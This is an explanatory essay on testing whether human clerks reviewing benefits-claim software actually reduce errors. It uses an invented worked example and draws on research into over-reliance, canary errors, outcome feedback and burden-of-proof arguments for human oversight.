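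A manager who wants clerks to review software's decisions on claims may be right that this would help. To find out, she can name the failure she wants to prevent, check whether clerks could prevent it, and decide what results would change her plan. She can then compare clerks and software on the same claims, record overrides and their outcomes, and plant known errors to see whether clerks catch them. These steps come from several researchers' proposals, and nobody seems to have tested them together.

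### Naming the failure

"Preventing mistakes" is too vague a goal, because different people are needed to catch different mistakes. When the manager reads the complaints, she finds that many of the claimants had just lost a job and that the software still had their old wages. The specific failure is therefore that outdated wage records lead the software to refuse people who are entitled to help. To prevent this, a clerk needs to know what the claimant earns now.

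A clerk who saw one claim at a time couldn't notice if the software refused people from one district more often than equally entitled people elsewhere. Someone would have to compare refusal rates across districts, and that might need to be someone other than the clerk. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers often need data from days or weeks of decisions, for example to check whether an AI treats groups fairly.

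### Checking whether clerks could prevent it

The manager should then check that the clerks have the information, time, skill and authority to prevent the failure. Gaube and colleagues divide this into five questions. Three concern monitoring: whether the overseer can get the relevant information, would notice it, and would interpret it correctly. The other two are whether she is able to intervene and whether the circumstances allow it.

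The manager's plan fails on the first question, because the clerks' screens show the same old wages that the software used. A clerk could phone the employer, but not in three minutes. The manager can fix this by giving clerks access to current payroll records, which take a minute to search.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) similarly proposes that organisations replace the claim that a human is in the loop with "explicit tests of reviewing power". An organisation would have to show that its reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence and authority, and that it protects them when they disagree with the machine. Clerks who get a bonus for clearing twenty claims an hour, for example, lose money whenever they stop to look something up. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and wouldn't let anyone who benefits from an approval do the checking.

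The manager should test the clerks on difficult claims as well as easy ones. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes two studies in which people often relied on an AI appropriately for easy decisions but relied on it far too much for difficult ones. A clerk who notices that a claimant's age is 400 may still miss a wage record that is six weeks old.

These checks can rule out a useless role with little effort, but they can't show that a plausible one works. Gaube and colleagues turned their questions into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down who did what revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can help people find gaps on paper, but Gaube and colleagues didn't test whether using it reduces harm.

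### Deciding what would change the plan

Before testing the clerks, the manager should write down what she will do in response to each possible result. Otherwise, if she already wants clerks to approve everything, she can search the results for a group of claims they handled well. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly recommend setting failure thresholds at which an organisation must stop or withdraw a whole system.

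She might decide to count a review as useful if at least two-thirds of the clerks' changes are right. Anything over half would improve accuracy, but the clerks' time also costs money. She then commits to the following plan:

- If the review is useful for both refusals and payments, clerks will approve every decision.
- If it is useful for only one of them, clerks will review only that kind.
- If it is useful for neither, the office will drop the approval step and spend the hours on something else.
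- If clerks working alone make fewer errors than the software, the office will stop using the software until someone improves it.

Some managers want a person involved for reasons other than accuracy, such as giving claimants someone to talk to. They should write that reason down and check whether involving a person achieves it, for example by counting how many claimants reach someone.

### Comparing clerks, software and both

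The office takes 1,000 past claims, and senior staff investigate each one thoroughly to establish the right decision. One group of clerks then decides the claims without seeing the software's answers. Another group reviews the software's decisions on the same claims, with three minutes for each.

The software refused 200 of the claims, 30 of them wrongly, and approved 800, 20 of them wrongly. The reviewing clerks corrected 12 of the wrongful refusals and 3 of the wrongful approvals. But they also approved 3 claims that the software had rightly refused, and refused 16 that it had rightly approved.

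| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks alone | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Software alone | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Clerks approve every decision | 34 | 20 | 54 |
| Clerks review refusals only | 18 | 23 | 41 |

The manager wanted clerks to prevent wrongful refusals, but having them approve every decision would slightly increase wrongful refusals, because the clerks refused more entitled people than they saved from refusal. Clerks do help if they review only refusals, since 12 of their 15 changes to refusals were right. Under her plan, she should therefore move them to reviewing refusals. With only 2,000 refusals a month, they would also have 15 minutes for each.

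The figures in the last row come from the three-minute reviews. Clerks might do better with more time, or worse once they see only refusals, so the office should test the new arrangement too.

Chance could easily explain the difference between 50 and 54 errors. The result for refusals is stronger, since 15 coin tosses would split 12 to 3 or more unevenly only about one time in 28. But this calculation treats the changes as independent, and one careless or unusually good clerk could have made many of them.

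A sample of 1,000 claims is far too small to assess rare failures. If the software makes a disastrous error once in 2,000 claims, a sample of that size has a 61% chance of containing none. To measure the clerks' catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, the office would need roughly 100 such errors, which would take 20 months to occur.

The test also takes a lot of time. If a thorough investigation takes an hour, 1,000 investigations use up two months of the review budget. That may be worthwhile for decisions about people's rent and food, but not for software that sorts the office's email.

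### Recording overrides and their outcomes

Clerks may behave differently after a year in the job than they did in a test, so the office needs to keep measuring. For each override, it should record the software's decision, the clerk's decision and her reason, and later find out which decision was right. Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest checking whether reviewers could actually change outcomes. If the payment system fails to apply half of the clerks' corrections, for example, even good corrections will often have no effect.

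The office also has to check some decisions that the clerks left alone. At the rates in the test, clerks would override 150 refusals a month and be right about 120 of them. A log of overrides alone would look good, but it would omit another 180 wrongful refusals that the clerks upheld. A random sample of 100 upheld refusals would include about ten wrongful ones. Whoever investigates the sample shouldn't know what the clerk decided, because they might side with a colleague.

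Green also recommends using such records to check for racial disparities. Clerks could improve overall accuracy while giving the benefit of the doubt mainly to claimants who resemble them.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for warning signs, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers disagreeing with the machine less often as they tire. But these signs are ambiguous. Clerks might override fewer refusals because they have stopped paying attention or because the software has improved.

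### Planting known errors

Planted errors can help distinguish these explanations, because the office knows how many there are. Anthropic used this method when it put dangerous commands into its testers' permission prompts. Mitchell and colleagues call such items "canaries", and suggest that people who miss them could take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

The benefits office could add 100 fictitious refusals based on out-of-date wages to the clerks' queue. If the clerks caught 35, their true catch rate for such errors would probably be between 26% and 45%. The planted refusals should copy past mistakes, both obvious and subtle, or the office will only learn how well clerks recognise a fake. Because the claimants are fictitious, no real person has to wait while the office tests its staff.

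Planted errors can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If a disastrous error normally occurs five times a month and the office plants another 100, clerks will see it 21 times as often. They may start looking for it, so the measured catch rate could be much higher than the usual rate for the five real ones. Planting fewer errors would distort behaviour less, but the office would take longer to estimate the catch rate.

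If the office rewards clerks for catching planted errors, clerks could catch every error by overturning all refusals, including the 1,700 correct ones a month. Mitchell and colleagues give this kind of problem as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. The office therefore has to measure harmful overrides as well. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge staff performance. Reporting results only for the whole team would reduce this risk, but the office then couldn't tell which clerk needed a break.

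### Helping reviewers improve

If clerks do badly in these tests, the office can try to help them before giving up on the role. In 2025, Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues examined why people get poor results from highly reliable decision aids. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which cites their paper, calls this *verschlimmbessern*, German for making something worse by trying to improve it. It suggests three causes: people responsible for a decision want to contribute something, they underestimate how good the machine is, and they tend to trust human judgement more.

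The first cause lies in the role as well as the person. If a clerk can contribute only by overriding the software, she may look for something to override. In-Mind recommends telling users what the machine is good and bad at. Telling a clerk that the software often goes wrong when someone has changed jobs in the past two months would help her more than telling her that it is 95% accurate, because it suggests which claims to check.

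In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested whether performance feedback helps people make better use of a decision aid. They report that participants gave a good aid too little weight and a poor one too much. They suggest that users may need to know how certain the aid's advice is in each case, as well as how reliable the aid is overall.

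Outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after each case, may still help. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 results and found that only 10 gave participants this feedback. A typical experiment had a single session with 30 cases and no practice, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

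Berger and colleagues compared human-AI combinations with the better of the human and the AI alone. The estimated effect was *g* = −0.17 in experiments without feedback and 0.12 in those with it. The evidence for a difference is weak, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.69.

The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Combinations did clearly worse than the better of the two when participants got explanations but no feedback (*g* = −0.31). They tended to do better when participants got both (*g* = 0.30), but this estimate comes from just 24 results and its interval includes zero. The difference may be because an explanation can make a wrong answer convincing, and people learn which explanations to distrust only if they find out how the cases ended.

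None of the experiments randomly assigned which participants received feedback. Researchers may have provided it mainly in tasks that suited human-AI teams anyway, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also note that feedback helps less if it is late or unreliable. Benefits clerks get feedback that is both, because a wrongly refused claimant may appeal months later or never. The investigated samples and planted errors could give clerks feedback within days.

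Clerks could also record their own decision before they see the software's. Green cites two studies in which asking people to decide first improved their decisions with an algorithm. But this takes time, and a clerk who has already decided may find it harder to accept that the software is right, so the office should test this change like any other. Mitchell and colleagues report early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, so the office can't tell whether the change works by asking clerks what they think of it.

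### Using the hours differently

People can contribute more if they work on the causes of errors. At the rates in the test, the software wrongly refuses 300 people a month, and clerks who reviewed every refusal would reverse about 120 of those errors. Suppose someone investigates a random sample and finds that late wage reports from employers cause 200 of the 300 wrongful refusals. If the office has the software wait for the latest report, it prevents all 200 without anyone having to approve a claim.

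After this repair, the office might divide its 500 hours as follows:

- 250 hours to review the 600 refusals most likely to be wrong, with 25 minutes for each
- 100 hours to investigate 100 random decisions, including payments
- 150 hours to hear 180 appeals, with 50 minutes for each

The best way to divide staff hours between the random sample and appeals depends on what the office finds. If the sample turns up few errors, the office can move hours to appeals. If many appeals succeed for the same reason, someone should look for another fault in the software.

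People also have to set the software's goals. Past claims can't tell it how many wrongful payments are acceptable to prevent one wrongful refusal. Officials should decide this openly, with advice from claimants and from clerks who know what a refusal does to a family. The decision affects every claim, so it gives people more influence than signing off 10,000 claims one by one would.

A person can also switch from making decisions to supervising automated ones. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) found that people tended to contribute less to the outcome when they supervised automation than when it advised them. Whether that makes the outcome worse depends on how good their changes would have been.

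### Green's burden of proof

The benefits office could skip these tests and have a manager announce that a clerk approves every decision. Green wants to prevent governments from doing this. He thinks officials should assume that human oversight is ineffective until an agency shows that it works.

The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the algorithm's role should depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision requires. Software could play a large part in checking whether a claimant's income is below a fixed limit, but a person should decide whether someone is suffering "exceptional hardship".

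An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to test the combination before using it. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the people who would do the job. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how they use the algorithm.

The agency would also have to publish its evidence and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. A benefits office would have to defend its figures in public, where claimants could point out, for example, that it tested only complete applications. This would make it harder for the office's leaders to blame a clerk later.

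In doubtful cases, Green would keep decisions entirely in human hands until research shows that the algorithm helps. But waiting for evidence can do harm too. In the invented test, clerks alone made 120 errors per 1,000 claims and the software made 50. If clerks were still deciding everything, each month of delay would mean about 700 avoidable errors. It might be fairer to compare any proposed arrangement with the present one, whether people or software now make the decisions.

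### Misusing the argument

A manager who wants to cut staff could use the same tests dishonestly. She could give clerks three minutes per claim and no payroll records, show that they catch almost nothing, and dismiss them. But her test would only show that clerks fail under those conditions. A fair test uses the best version of the role that the office can afford, and someone with no stake in the savings should run it. The manager will also find it harder to use the result to justify a budget cut if she has to say in advance how the clerks' hours will be reassigned should the approval step fail.

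A small test can fail to detect a real benefit. If a sample contains only three serious errors and the clerks miss all of them, their true catch rate could still be as high as about 70%.

An office could also cite a poor result to avoid accountability, arguing that nobody can be responsible for decisions that people can't usefully check. To prevent this, Kasneci and Kasneci propose naming a person who is responsible for the safety of the whole system. That person should be able to change or stop the software, which a clerk who approves individual claims usually can't do.

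Good test results can also be misleading. Green argues that even perfect oversight wouldn't justify a system that is unjust when it works correctly, and might make such a system harder to oppose. If the law excludes people who need help, clerks who correct every error will only enforce the exclusion more accurately.

### A question for individuals

Someone without the time or authority to run a test can still reverse the question and ask whether the evidence would justify adding this step if the process already ran well without it. Suppose the benefits office had used its software for three years without clerks, with few errors and a good appeals service. If someone then proposed spending 500 hours a month on having clerks approve every claim, most people would ask what the clerks would catch. They should ask the same about clerks who already do this job.

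It helps to ask whether an organisation would add a human check if it didn't already have one, because removing a safeguard feels riskier than never having had it, and whoever removes it may be blamed for the next error. But there can be good reasons to keep a check that one wouldn't add. Other staff may depend on it, or it may be expensive to bring back. Organisations should therefore also ask the reverse question: if clerks already approved every claim and the process ran well, would the evidence justify removing them?

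The question works badly for rare disasters, because a process can run well for years by luck. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, there is a 73% chance of going three years without one. In such cases, it is better to ask whether the person could recognise the disaster and stop it.

The reversal question is only an aid to reasoning, and it appears to be untested. The closest tested methods, such as training or deciding before seeing the machine's answer, have had mixed results. They are also meant for people who work with a machine, rather than for people judging whether a process needs a human step.
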